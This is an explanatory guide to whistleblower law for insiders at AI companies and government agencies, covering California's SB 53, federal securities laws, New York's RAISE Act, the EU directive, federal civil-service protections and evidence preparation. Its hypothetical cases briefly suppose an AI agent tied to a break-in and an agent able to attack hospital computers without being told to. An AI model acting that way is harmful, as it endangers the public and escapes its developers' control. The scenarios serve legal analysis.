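Early drafts of the California law protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, reports that most of them lost protection in amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final vote. A California State Assembly analysis also lists the removal of contractors. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended covering contractors and third parties as well as employees.

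Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said he couldn't recall the reasons for the changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a group that co-sponsored it, gave the Public Press the companies' side, saying that if too many people had these protections, more of them might use them unfairly, and that AI companies wanted to protect their trade secrets. This worry is reasonable for reports to the press, which SB 53 never protected, but less convincing for a confidential letter to the attorney general.

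Another objection is that the section was unnecessary. *More on SB 53*, a post on the blog Out of Control, argues that California already had significant protections and that the new ones have serious side effects. The existing law covered most of what an employee might report, but it did not protect someone who warned of a danger that was legal.

SB 53 can protect employees who report a catastrophic risk before it causes harm, because the risk only has to be foreseeable. The Public Press goes too far in saying that the law mostly protects employees only after somebody has been hurt. Three of the four critical safety incidents do require actual harm, but those definitions mainly determine which employees the law covers and what the company must report. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy complained that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage would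 follow. The employee needs reasonable cause for their belief, not proof, but estimating whether an untested model could kill 50 people or 40 is hard enough to discourage people from reporting.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Federal law protects employees of AI companies mainly when they report that someone has deceived investors. Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports of mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, violations of SEC rules, and breaches of federal law on fraud against shareholders. Employees can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, or a manager or investigator inside the company. A safety warning is protected only if it is also a warning about fraud, for example when the company has told shareholders that a known fault doesn't exist.

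Sarbanes-Oxley protects many more AI workers than it did a year ago. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November and that SpaceX, which owns xAI, did so in June. Google and Meta were public long before. OpenAI filed confidential preliminary papers in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but that probably isn't enough to bring its staff under the law. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended Sarbanes-Oxley to employees of private contractors that work for public companies. Some lower courts have since limited this to frauds that involve the public company, so having a public company as a customer may not protect staff at a private AI developer.

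The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 has better remedies than Sarbanes-Oxley. An employee who wins gets double her lost pay. She can also go straight to federal court and usually has years to file, while Sarbanes-Oxley gives her 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department. If she earned $400,000 a year and spent a year out of work, she could recover $800,000 in back pay under Dodd-Frank and $400,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley.

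In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, because Congress defined "whistleblower" that way. Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty, a property company that owns data centres. He said it fired him after he told senior managers about suspected violations of securities law. He had not told the SEC, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. The SEC's rules now require the report to be in writing and to come before the retaliation.

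The ruling follows the statute's wording closely, but it gives employees a reason to bypass their managers. Companies generally want to hear about problems first. An employee who reports a problem internally loses the claim to double back pay if her company fires her before she writes to the SEC.

Dodd-Frank can also protect people at private companies, since those sell shares to investors too. *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, a guide by the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, suggests that the SEC's programme may cover a private company that has filed a Form D, the notice of a share sale exempt from full registration. As an example of what to report, the firm gives a mismatch between a company's public statements and its internal reality. But the statement has to matter to investors, and an insider who thinks a company has described its model honestly but is wrong to release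 it has nothing to report to the SEC.

### New York's RAISE Act and its older law

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the rewrite brought the act close to California's SB 53, but the act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than SB 53's 15 days.

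The act does not directly protect whistleblowers. An early draft would have let employees who suffered retaliation ask a court for interim relief, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, does not ban retaliation or give individuals a right to sue. It does create a way for members of the public, including insiders, to report incidents to a new state office. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so it could ignore an insider whose company had already persuaded it that she was unreliable.

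New York employees have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is probably the best American whistleblower law for AI. According to the text on FindLaw, it covers former employees and independent contractors, and it protects reports of violations of law or of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. It also covers someone who has only threatened to report, such as an employee who says she will go to a regulator if nothing changes. That provision wouldn't help an employee who has kept quiet but whose manager has guessed her plans.

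Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor would conceal the evidence or already knows and won't act. She has two years to sue, and if a court finds that her claim had no basis in law or fact, it can order her to pay the company's legal fees.

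A federal challenge could overturn SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and DWT thinks these two could be prime targets. Sections 1102.5 and 740 are much safer because they apply to every industry. If SB 53 were overturned, California employees would lose their protection for reporting dangers that don't break any law, and no federal law would replace it unless Congress passed something like the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

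### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. From 2 August 2026 those include the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, according to *Whistleblowing in Focus*, written by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb in January 2026. By then the European Commission had proposed postponing the act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal didn't change the article that applies the directive to the act, so protection should have started on time. But a company can't breach a rule that isn't yet in force, so an insider needs to check that the particular duty applied at the time of the company's conduct.

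In November 2025 the Commission opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches anonymously to the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for the most powerful models. Until August 2026, people who used the tool were protected only if their report also concerned a subject that the directive already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection, personal data or information security. Since then, the directive has treated a report to the AI Office like a report to a national authority. If an employer later identifies an anonymous reporter, that person has the same protection as someone who gave their name.

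The directive's list of forbidden retaliation is especially useful against discrediting because it includes harm to a person's reputation, "particularly in social media", and psychiatric or medical referrals. American laws mostly leave an insider to argue that such things count as retaliation. Under the directive, once she shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons. She can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

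These rights work through each country's own law, so an engineer in Dublin would sue under Irish legislation. Her colleague in San Francisco could send the AI Office the same report but would struggle to enforce a European right against a dismissal in California.

### Agreements not to criticise the employer

A company can also keep insiders quiet by contract. A confidentiality agreement protects information, such as a model's design. A non-disparagement agreement covers opinions, so it can stop a former employee from calling the company careless even if she reveals nothing secret.

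Departing OpenAI employees stood to lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. William Saunders, a researcher who left in February 2024, told a Senate hearing that the agreement also forbade them to tell anybody they had signed it, according to San Francisco Public Press. The secrecy made the agreement more effective, because outsiders who noticed that former employees weren't criticising OpenAI couldn't know they had promised not to.

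Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign a promise not to disparage OpenAI, and he had no good reason to think a court would save his equity. Sayidali and colleagues describe his legal protection as "scant". When the press reported the terms in May 2024, the embarrassment led OpenAI to say it would not take back vested equity and to release most former employees from the promise.

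In the "Right to Warn" letter, published that June, he and others asked AI companies for four commitments: to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let people raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, to allow open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. The signatories accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

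SEC Rule 21F-17 already limited these contracts. It prohibits impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers companies that aren't publicly traded. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI in August 2024, concerned that its agreements might hinder whistleblowing. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC, and it depends on the SEC to enforce it. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), advice to employers from the law firm Debevoise, reports that the SEC now gives such cases less emphasis.

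California has since made some of the letter's requests law. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the recipients it lists or making reports protected by section 1102.5. It also requires the anonymous internal route, but that route need not lead to an independent organisation. The law doesn't mention equity, as the Public Press points out, but cancelling an employee's shares because she had written to the attorney general would presumably be retaliation.

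None of this gives Californian employees a right to warn the public. A former employee who has signed a non-disparagement agreement can describe a danger to the attorney general, but she may still break the contract if she responds in a newspaper to her former employer's attacks. OpenAI's retreat also concerned vested equity, whereas the engineer in Case A holds shares that vest next year, and she would usually lose those if the company dismissed her before then.

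### Case A under each law

The engineer in Case A reported the break-in to her head of security, and the company then fired her for copying log files. If she works in California, section 1102.5 is her best protection. She needed only reasonable cause to believe that the break-in was a crime, even if it turned out not to be one. It doesn't matter that the security team already knew about it. Her case is weakest on the log files, because the company will say it fired her to protect trade secrets. Her case would be stronger if she had described the logs and said where to find them instead of copying them.

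SB 53 gives her little extra protection. She may not be a covered employee, and stolen files fall far short of the law's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The company probably had no duty to report the break-in to the state, since a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. But if the company is a large developer and its published framework promised to notify victims, it broke SB 53 by ignoring that promise, and she could report the violation.

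Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't cover her because the company is privately held. Even if the company had been public, the law wouldn't have covered her message, which mentioned a crime against another organisation and not a fraud on investors. It could have covered her then if, for example, she had also objected to a plan to tell shareholders that the company's agents had never caused a serious incident. She would have to reasonably believe what she wrote, so a lawyer couldn't turn just any safety dispute into a fraud claim this way. Dodd-Frank doesn't help her because, like Somers, she told her own company and not the SEC.

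In New York, section 740 would probably protect her. Its definition of "supervisor" includes a manager with authority to correct the violation, which fits a head of security. If she wanted to go to a regulator, she could argue that the company had already had a chance to act. A colleague in the Dublin office would have a good case under the directive if the copied files contained personal data. The colleague might also have a case under the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, although a theft of files may not be serious enough.

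### If the danger is lawful

Now suppose no break-in has happened. Tests suggest the agent could attack hospital computers without being told to, but the company plans to release it next week because it considers its safeguards good enough. The engineer writes to the head of security that the release is legal but could kill people.

Section 1102.5 no longer protects her, because she hasn't reported a legal violation. The *Contreras* case suggests that she might have had a claim if she had reasonably believed the release was illegal, even though she would have been wrong.

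In this situation, California's SB 53 protects her message if she is a covered employee and reasonably believes that a single attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It doesn't protect her message if she expects 20 deaths, or if she fears that criminals will direct the agent themselves. In New York, Section 740 would cover her in all of these cases if the danger was substantial and specific. The federal laws would still require her to show that the company had deceived investors.

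In Europe the release might be unlawful. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a report that the company had skipped the assessment would describe a breach. If the company had assessed the risks properly but reached a conclusion she disagreed with, the directive would probably not protect her.

Timing is most dangerous for an employee in California. If she plans to write to the attorney general on Tuesday about a danger that breaks no law, and the company finds out and fires her on Monday, she could be unprotected. Section 1102.5 covers people who "may disclose" violations of law, but not lawful dangers. SB 53 does cover lawful dangers, but only once the employee has disclosed them. A short, dated message to her manager on the previous Friday would have counted as a disclosure under SB 53, even if her letter to the attorney general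 was still a draft.

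## Checking which laws cover a government employee or contractor

Federal employees in the United States have one large advantage over the engineer in California. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken, and most civil servants can take an unclassified warning to anyone, including a newspaper. But employees depend on two small agencies to enforce the act. The president can dismiss the leaders of both, and some government workers can't take a retaliation claim to either.

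### What the Whistleblower Protection Act covers

The act forbids officials from punishing an employee for disclosing what he reasonably believes is a breach of a law or regulation, an abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or waste of public money, or a substantial and specific danger to the public. His belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer could reach the same conclusion from the facts the employee knew or could easily have found out. The act also protects people who help an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or who refuse an order that would require them to break the law.

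Disagreement with a lawful policy isn't protected unless the employee reasonably believes the policy leads to one of those wrongs. An employee can take classified information only to certain officials, and the act doesn't protect a public disclosure that a statute specifically prohibits. But an agency can't extend these limits with its own secrecy rules. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to take marshals off some flights, because only a regulation prohibited the disclosure.

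The punishment must be a "personnel action", which includes a dismissal, a transfer, a poor appraisal, an order to see a psychiatrist and any significant change in duties or working conditions. The act therefore covers several tactics that employers use to discredit people. A 2017 law also bans looking at an employee's medical records to help retaliate against him, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*. Rumours and hostile remarks to the press are not on the list of personnel actions. An employee can use them as evidence of a manager's motive, but has no claim without a personnel action.

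### From a complaint to a court

Suppose an agency moves an employee to a job in the records store after he reports wrongdoing. He first complains to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an independent agency that investigates retaliation against federal staff. If OSC finds a good case, it can negotiate with his agency or bring the case before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which works much like a court for the civil service. While it investigates, OSC can also ask a Board member to suspend the transfer for 45 days, a form of *interim relief*.

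If OSC closes his file, he normally has 65 days from the date of the closing letter to take the case to the Board himself. He can also go to the Board if OSC hasn't acted within 120 days. The Board will consider only the disclosures and reprisals he raised with OSC, so a careless first complaint can damage his case a year later. An administrative judge holds a hearing without a jury and applies the contributing-factor test. The losing side can ask the Board's members to review the decision, and the employee can then go to a federal appeals court.

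A fired employee can usually skip OSC and appeal straight to the Board within 30 days, with retaliation as one of his arguments. He generally has to choose one route and keep to it.

OSC also handles the warning itself, separately from any retaliation. Within 45 days, its lawyers recommend what to do with the disclosure. They may send it to the head of the agency, who must investigate and report back. The weakness is that the agency investigates itself, but the whistleblower can comment on its findings, and OSC sends the report and comments to the president and Congress and publishes them. If the agency calls him unreliable in its report, readers can also see his answer.

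### The two agencies in late 2026

OSC received 9,820 new cases in fiscal year 2025, 57 per cent more than the year before, and had about 123 staff. It reports 397 favourable outcomes in cases about prohibited treatment of employees, the fifth-highest total in its history. In *Testimony of Charles N. Baldis* (2026), Baldis told senators that 282 favourable outcomes concerned retaliation against whistleblowers. These totals don't give a success rate, because the 9,820 cases also include disclosures and complaints about political campaigning at work.

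*Trump Nominates Baldis to Replace Fired US Special Counsel* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that President Trump fired the previous Special Counsel and that his first choice of successor withdrew after opposition in the Senate. Charles Baldis, who had helped run the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) since April 2025, took over after his confirmation, which *Senate Confirms Charles Baldis as Special Counsel of OSC* (OSC, 2026) announced in August. *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), complains that OSC cut its target for referring disclosures from 60 in fiscal year 2024 to 20 in 2026. Baldis replied to critics in Government Executive (2026) that most of the office's work isn't partisan and that inaccurate criticism discourages employees from using the office. Both could be right. A lower target is a bad sign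 for someone who wants OSC to refer a warning, but it isn't much evidence of how the office treats retaliation claims.

The Board is in worse shape, having had too few members to decide appeals from 2017 to 2022 and again for most of 2025, after Trump fired its Democratic member, Cathy Harris. Two Republicans now run it and the third seat is vacant, according to FedManager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies*. If either withdraws from a case because of a conflict of interest, the Board can't rule, and the administrative judge's decision stands. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026) calculated that by April 2026 this had happened in about 40 per cent of appeals from administrative judges' decisions.

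Henry Kerner accounted for more than 100 of the withdrawals, nearly all in whistleblower retaliation cases. He ran the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) until 2023, and he withdraws from anything it handled while he was in charge. This shouldn't affect someone who first complains to OSC now. The default also protects employees who won before the administrative judge, though few do.

The Board may no longer be independent. In 2026 the Supreme Court held that presidents can fire members of independent agencies at will, and it then declined to hear Harris's case, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. The president can therefore fire the two people who judge a whistleblower's claim against the government for a decision the president dislikes. *The Merit Systems Protection Board's Independence Is Dead* (Bednar, 2026) had already called the Board "a shell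 of its former self". Kerner's record is some evidence of independence, since as Special Counsel he accused 13 senior officials of Trump's first administration of campaigning illegally, but at that time the law still appeared to protect people in such posts from being fired at will.

### Schedule Policy/Career

About 8,000 federal employees lost access to OSC's retaliation process in June 2026, when an executive order moved them into Schedule Policy/Career, a new category for career staff whose jobs influence policy. Their agencies can dismiss them at will. OPM, the government's personnel office, argues in the rule behind the change, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service*, that supervisors have great difficulty removing people for poor performance or misconduct. Its director, Scott Kupor, said staff may disagree with the administration's priorities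 but may not "actively thwart or undermine" them, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026).

On paper, these employees keep the same protection from retaliation. OPM's *Policy Template*, a model for agencies to adapt, copies the act's list of forbidden practices almost word for word. But under the template an employee has only 15 business days to complain, while OSC normally considers events from the past three years. The complaint goes to the agency's general counsel, the chief lawyer, who usually defends the agency. That office must choose an unbiased official to decide the case within 60 days of the complaint. The agency's head or general counsel can reopen the decision, but the employee can't appeal it. Staff with a union contract may also be able to use its grievance procedure.

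POGO's *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* argues that protection without independent enforcement is "merely symbolic". That may be too strong, since some general counsels will surely take enforcement seriously. But an employee whose credibility is already in doubt needs his case decided by someone who hasn't heard the rumours, and an official in his own agency's legal office may well have heard them.

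The category covers fewer than the 50,000 posts the administration first expected. Bednar (2026) notes in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* that 97 per cent of the posts are at or above the top grade of the general pay scale. But the list includes lawyers, personnel managers and scientists, and he expects it to grow. Unions and campaign groups have sued to stop the policy. The category now includes many of the managers who could confirm a junior colleague's account of how an agency uses AI, and they have more to lose by doing so.

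### When the government relies on the Constitution

The administration has also fired some employees by citing Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, instead of civil service law. Two immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, appealed to the Board after the Justice Department fired them without the usual procedure. An administrative judge ruled for them, but the Board dismissed their cases in March 2026.

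MSPB's *Case Report for March 27, 2026* (2026) summarises the Board's test for whether it can hear an employee's appeal. The Board first asks whether the employee is an "inferior officer", someone who holds a permanent post with significant legal authority. It can't hear the appeal if the employee is one and also has more than limited duties or some policymaking or administrative authority. An agency can't avoid the Board just by citing Article II, because the employee is entitled to argue that the test doesn't fit them. Bloomberg Law's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026) reports that the full Federal Circuit appeals court agreed in June to review the decision.

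Some of these employees have reached an ordinary trial court instead. Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, sued over her dismissal, and the government argued that she had to go to the Board. Judge Jesse Furman disagreed in April because the government had relied only on the Constitution, not civil service law, to fire her (CBS News). In October he ordered the Justice Department to reinstate her with back pay, and the department appealed (Lorrain, 2026, *Judge Rules Against Politicalization of DOJ’s Workforce*). In December another judge let a similar challenge by a former immigration judge go ahead (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

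Comey's case wasn't about whistleblowing, and higher courts may reverse the ruling. For now, an employee should check which legal authority the dismissal letter cites before choosing where to appeal. The right place to appeal may keep changing. *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* (Wagner, 2026) describes rules that move several kinds of appeal from the Board to the personnel office, which answers to the president.

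### Investigations and security clearances

An agency can investigate a whistleblower in bad faith without breaking the Whistleblower Protection Act. Leonard Sistek, a director at the Department of Veterans Affairs, reported concerns about how the department handled money, and the department later investigated him. In *Sistek v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2020), the Federal Circuit held that a retaliatory investigation is not itself a personnel action. The investigation can support a claim if it leads to a personnel action or significantly changes the employee's working conditions. An employee who proves retaliation can also recover the money he spent defending himself against a retaliatory investigation.

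Congress had considered going further, but worried that agencies would hesitate to open legitimate inquiries. That fear is reasonable, but as a result, an official who only wants to discredit an employee can open an inquiry, let other people know about it and close it a year later without charges, and the employee may have no claim.

Losing a security clearance is worse, because many government jobs require one. Thomas Egan lost his job at a navy submarine base after the navy refused him a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Board can't review the reasons for such a refusal. It can check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the agency refused or withdrew it, and whether the agency followed the proper procedure. The court reasoned that security officials are better placed than outsiders to predict whether someone will betray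 secrets. Lower courts have applied the ruling to whistleblowers, so the Board can't weigh even strong evidence that an agency withdrew a clearance in retaliation.

Congress has since banned agencies from withdrawing a clearance to punish a protected disclosure. Any appeal stays inside the executive branch, where inspectors general review the case. Withdrawing a clearance also damages a person's credibility in a way that a poor appraisal doesn't, because listeners learn that the government no longer trusts him with secrets. The evidence for the decision may itself be secret.

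### Intelligence agencies and the FBI

The Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't cover staff of the CIA, the National Security Agency or other intelligence agencies. A separate law protects reports to a supervisor, the agency's head, an inspector general, the Director of National Intelligence or the congressional intelligence committees, but not to the press. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to an inspector general and then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case. The panel only makes recommendations, and no court reviews the result.

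The main reason for this is secrecy, since a public hearing about a flawed AI targeting system might reveal how the system works. But the arrangement depends heavily on the inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them across the government in January 2025.

The FBI also has its own law. *Parkinson v. Department of Justice* (2017) held that FBI staff had to take retaliation claims through the Justice Department, not the Board. Congress changed this in late 2022, and they can now go to the Board after a final decision or a wait of 180 days. Losing a clearance is still hard to challenge there. In *Garret O'Boyle v. DOJ*, an FBI employee argued that the Board should have ruled on the loss of his Top Secret clearance, but the appeals court found that the Board had no jurisdiction. Blaze News' *FBI settles for retaliating against 8 whistleblowers who exposed bureau corruption* reports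 that the bureau later settled with a group including Michael Zummer, an agent who lost his clearance after reporting possible misconduct by prosecutors. The outlet is strongly partisan, and a settlement doesn't prove retaliation.

### People whom managers take for whistleblowers

Federal law can protect government employees who are attacked before they disclose anything, a situation that California's SB 53 leaves open. The Board held in *King v. Department of the Army* (2011) that the act can protect an employee who has disclosed nothing if officials believed he had made, or intended to make, the kind of disclosure it protects. The rule covers an employee whom managers wrongly blame for a leak or correctly suspect of drafting a complaint.

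The Supreme Court used similar reasoning about free speech in *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016). A police officer had collected a campaign sign for his bedridden mother, and his superiors demoted him because they thought he supported the candidate. The court let him sue even though he had not been campaigning, because punishing an employee by mistake frightens other employees just as much.

The employee still has to prove what the officials believed. A message that reads "he's going to the inspector general" would be excellent evidence, but one that calls him a troublemaker would not be enough, since that could refer to many kinds of behavior. He also has to show a personnel action, so the doctrine doesn't help if managers respond to their suspicion only with gossip or an investigation.

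### Contractors

Private companies build much of the AI that governments use, and their staff may know more about a system than the officials who sign off on its output. Two similar federal laws, one for defence contracts and one for most others, protect employees of contractors, subcontractors and organisations that receive grants. They cover reports of gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority and violations of law connected with a federal contract, and reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

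The employee can report to Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, law enforcement, a court, the official who oversees the contract, or someone at the company whose job is to investigate. The law doesn't cover reports to the press. If the company retaliates, she has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general. If the agency refuses to order a remedy, or 210 days pass without one, she can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. Her employer can't make her give up these rights in an employment contract. The ban on retaliation generally applies even if a government official asked the company to get rid of her, which matters when the agency has something to hide.

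In this respect, a contractor's engineer is better off than a civil servant working alongside them. These laws could also help staff at the large AI companies that sell models to the government, if what they report relates to one of those contracts. Work for intelligence agencies falls under the weaker rules for intelligence staff.

| Worker | Who first decides a retaliation claim | Court | Are reports to the press protected? |
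|---|---|---|---|
| Most civil servants | OSC investigates, the Board decides | Appeals court, after the Board | Yes, if unclassified and no statute forbids it |
| Schedule Policy/Career | The agency's own lawyers | None in the model policy | Yes, on paper |
| FBI staff | The Justice Department, then the Board | Appeals court, after the Board | No |
| Intelligence staff | An inspector general | None | No |
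| Most contractors' employees | The agency, after an inspector general investigates | Trial court, with a jury | No |

### Two disclosures from 2025

Daniel Berulis worked in IT at the National Labor Relations Board, which deals with disputes between employers and unions. In April 2025 he sent a sworn statement to Congress and OSC about DOGE, the cost-cutting team then associated with Elon Musk. He said DOGE staff had obtained sweeping access to the agency's systems, about 10 gigabytes of data had then left the network, and somebody had turned off monitoring tools. He also described a threatening note taped to his door, with photographs of him apparently taken by a drone. The agency said that DOGE had neither asked for access nor received it, and that it had investigated and found no breach.

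These accounts contradict each other on a point that access records should settle, but Berulis said some records were missing. A surge in outgoing data doesn't by itself show who took the data or what it contained. Even so, he gave investigators dates, volumes and account names to check, which is far more useful than a general warning that DOGE was dangerous.

Charles Borges was the chief data officer of the Social Security Administration. In August 2025 he told the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) and Congress that DOGE staff had copied a database with the personal details of more than 300 million people to a cloud system without independent security checks. He warned that the data could be stolen. The agency replied that the data sat in a long-established environment walled off from the internet, and that it knew of no compromise. Its reply dealt mostly with whether a theft had happened,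 which he hadn't claimed.

Borges resigned days later, saying that he had been excluded and isolated and that the agency had effectively forced him out. The law can treat such a resignation as a dismissal, but the employee has to prove that he had no real choice. In January 2026 the Justice Department told a court that DOGE staff at the agency had shared Social Security data through an outside server the agency hadn't approved. This makes Borges's general worry about controls more believable, but it doesn't prove his particular claim, which was about a different transfer.

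Both men's cases concern who could access government data, and neither man reported a decision made by AI. The cases are useful here because others could check each man's claims without trusting him.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, though not modern AI, shows what can happen when an agency ignores warnings about an automated decision. From 2015 to 2019, it took people's annual income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the year and demanded repayment if the result didn't match what they had declared to the welfare agency.

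The arithmetic failed for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Her A$26,000 income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The system would treat her as having earned that amount in each fortnight for which she had truthfully declared no income, and she would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise. The government wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people this way.

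In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income like this didn't fit the law. Front-line staff also objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who checked debts, told her managers that the system was wrong and in 2017 wrote to the head of the department. Senior officials dismissed such concerns, and the scheme ran for more than two years after that.

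The commission also found that Alan Tudge, the minister responsible, had abused his power by using information about welfare recipients in the media to distract from the scheme's problems and discourage criticism. Tudge strongly rejected the finding. The people concerned were claimants who had complained in public, not insiders, but officials who saw claimants' personal information reach the newspapers could reasonably have wondered whether their own might be used the same way.

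Taylor had seen the debts the system produced, and her objection was right. But her managers could treat it as one employee's opinion about a policy ministers had approved. Only court cases and a public inquiry brought the legal advice and the staff warnings together.

### Case B under these rules

We assume the analyst in Case B works for a US federal agency. If he worked for a state, as many people who decide disability claims do, he would depend mainly on state law.

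The agency will say that using a model to recommend decisions is a lawful policy he dislikes. He needs to connect what he saw to something on the act's list. The strongest link would be a statute or regulation that requires an official to decide each claim. He could also point to an April 2025 memo in which the White House budget office told agencies to keep suitable human oversight of AI used in important decisions, such as those about benefits, though he should check that it is still in force. Otherwise, he could argue that refusing claims without real review is an abuse of authority because it harms people's rights.

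The employee only has to show that a disinterested observer could reasonably conclude, from the facts he knew or could easily have found out, that the model made the decisions. It supports his case that the officials signed files a few seconds apart and changed almost no decisions. But they might have read the files on another screen the day before. If he could easily have checked this and didn't, his belief looks less reasonable. The officials may also have changed so few decisions because the model is accurate, so the time they spent on each file is better evidence.

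Losing the promotion last year can't be retaliation, because it happened before he noticed anything. If his supervisors remove his access to the timing data because they think he is about to call the inspector general, he may have a claim before he reports anything, provided the change to his duties is significant. If they only investigate how he obtained a spreadsheet, he probably has no claim under *Sistek* until they discipline him, though an order to see a psychiatrist would count immediately.

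The analyst probably isn't in Schedule Policy/Career, because analysts at his level rarely are. He decides no claims, so the Board's reasoning about immigration judges shouldn't apply to him either. The officials who sign the letters may be less protected. He would be safest disclosing to OSC, the inspector general or Congress. He could also give a journalist the average time per decision, but privacy statutes may forbid him from releasing claimants' files.

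If an engineer at the company that built the model knows that the officials never open the files, she could report this to the inspector general under the contractor law. Her account would be especially valuable because it wouldn't depend on his.

Investigators will want direct evidence of what the model did, because people often can't establish this from the outcome. During the 2026 war with Iran, a US strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, whose system helped select targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November, but its silence isn't evidence that it is concealing an AI's role. The analyst should be just as careful about his own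 agency, because the signature times can show that officials barely looked at the letters but not that anyone meant to deceive the claimants.

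## Preparing the evidence and choosing where to report

An insider has the most control over her evidence before anyone suspects that she will report. Once her employer suspects her, it can cut off her access within minutes, and anything she writes may look like a reply to what managers have said about her. She should take legal advice first, then keep a dated record, collect proof of her good work, separate what she saw from what she inferred, look for a second witness, and finally choose whom to report to. If she sees an imminent danger, she may have only a day, in which case the legal advice and the dated record matter most.

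### Taking legal advice

Legal advice comes first because an insider usually can't undo a mistake in handling documents or choosing whom to tell. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people working on advanced AI, advises seeing an independent lawyer before any high-stakes report, even an internal one. The company's lawyers can't fill this role because they must act in the company's interest.

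A lawyer can check which laws apply, whether the insider's contract puts her shares at risk, and which records she may keep. The advice on records matters most for her credibility, because employers often accuse insiders of mishandling confidential information. That accusation is much harder to support against someone who has followed a lawyer's instructions about documents.

Dave Joch, a partner at an American employment law firm, says in Outten & Golden's *Why Whistleblowers Should be Wary of AI* (2026) that most whistleblower lawyers assess a case for free. AIWI's Contact Hub connects insiders with specialist non-profits and free legal help, and AIWI also offers grants for legal defence. Psst.org is another non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the technology industry.

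Joch warns mainly about chatbots, which more and more of his clients use to write everything from case summaries to their first email to him. Conversations with a lawyer are normally privileged, meaning the other side can't demand to see them, but sharing the same facts with a chatbot may end that protection. The prompts are also records, and courts have begun ordering people to hand them over. In February 2026 a judge in Manhattan held that a defendant couldn't claim privilege over documents he had sent to his lawyers, because he had written them with an AI service that wasn't confidential.

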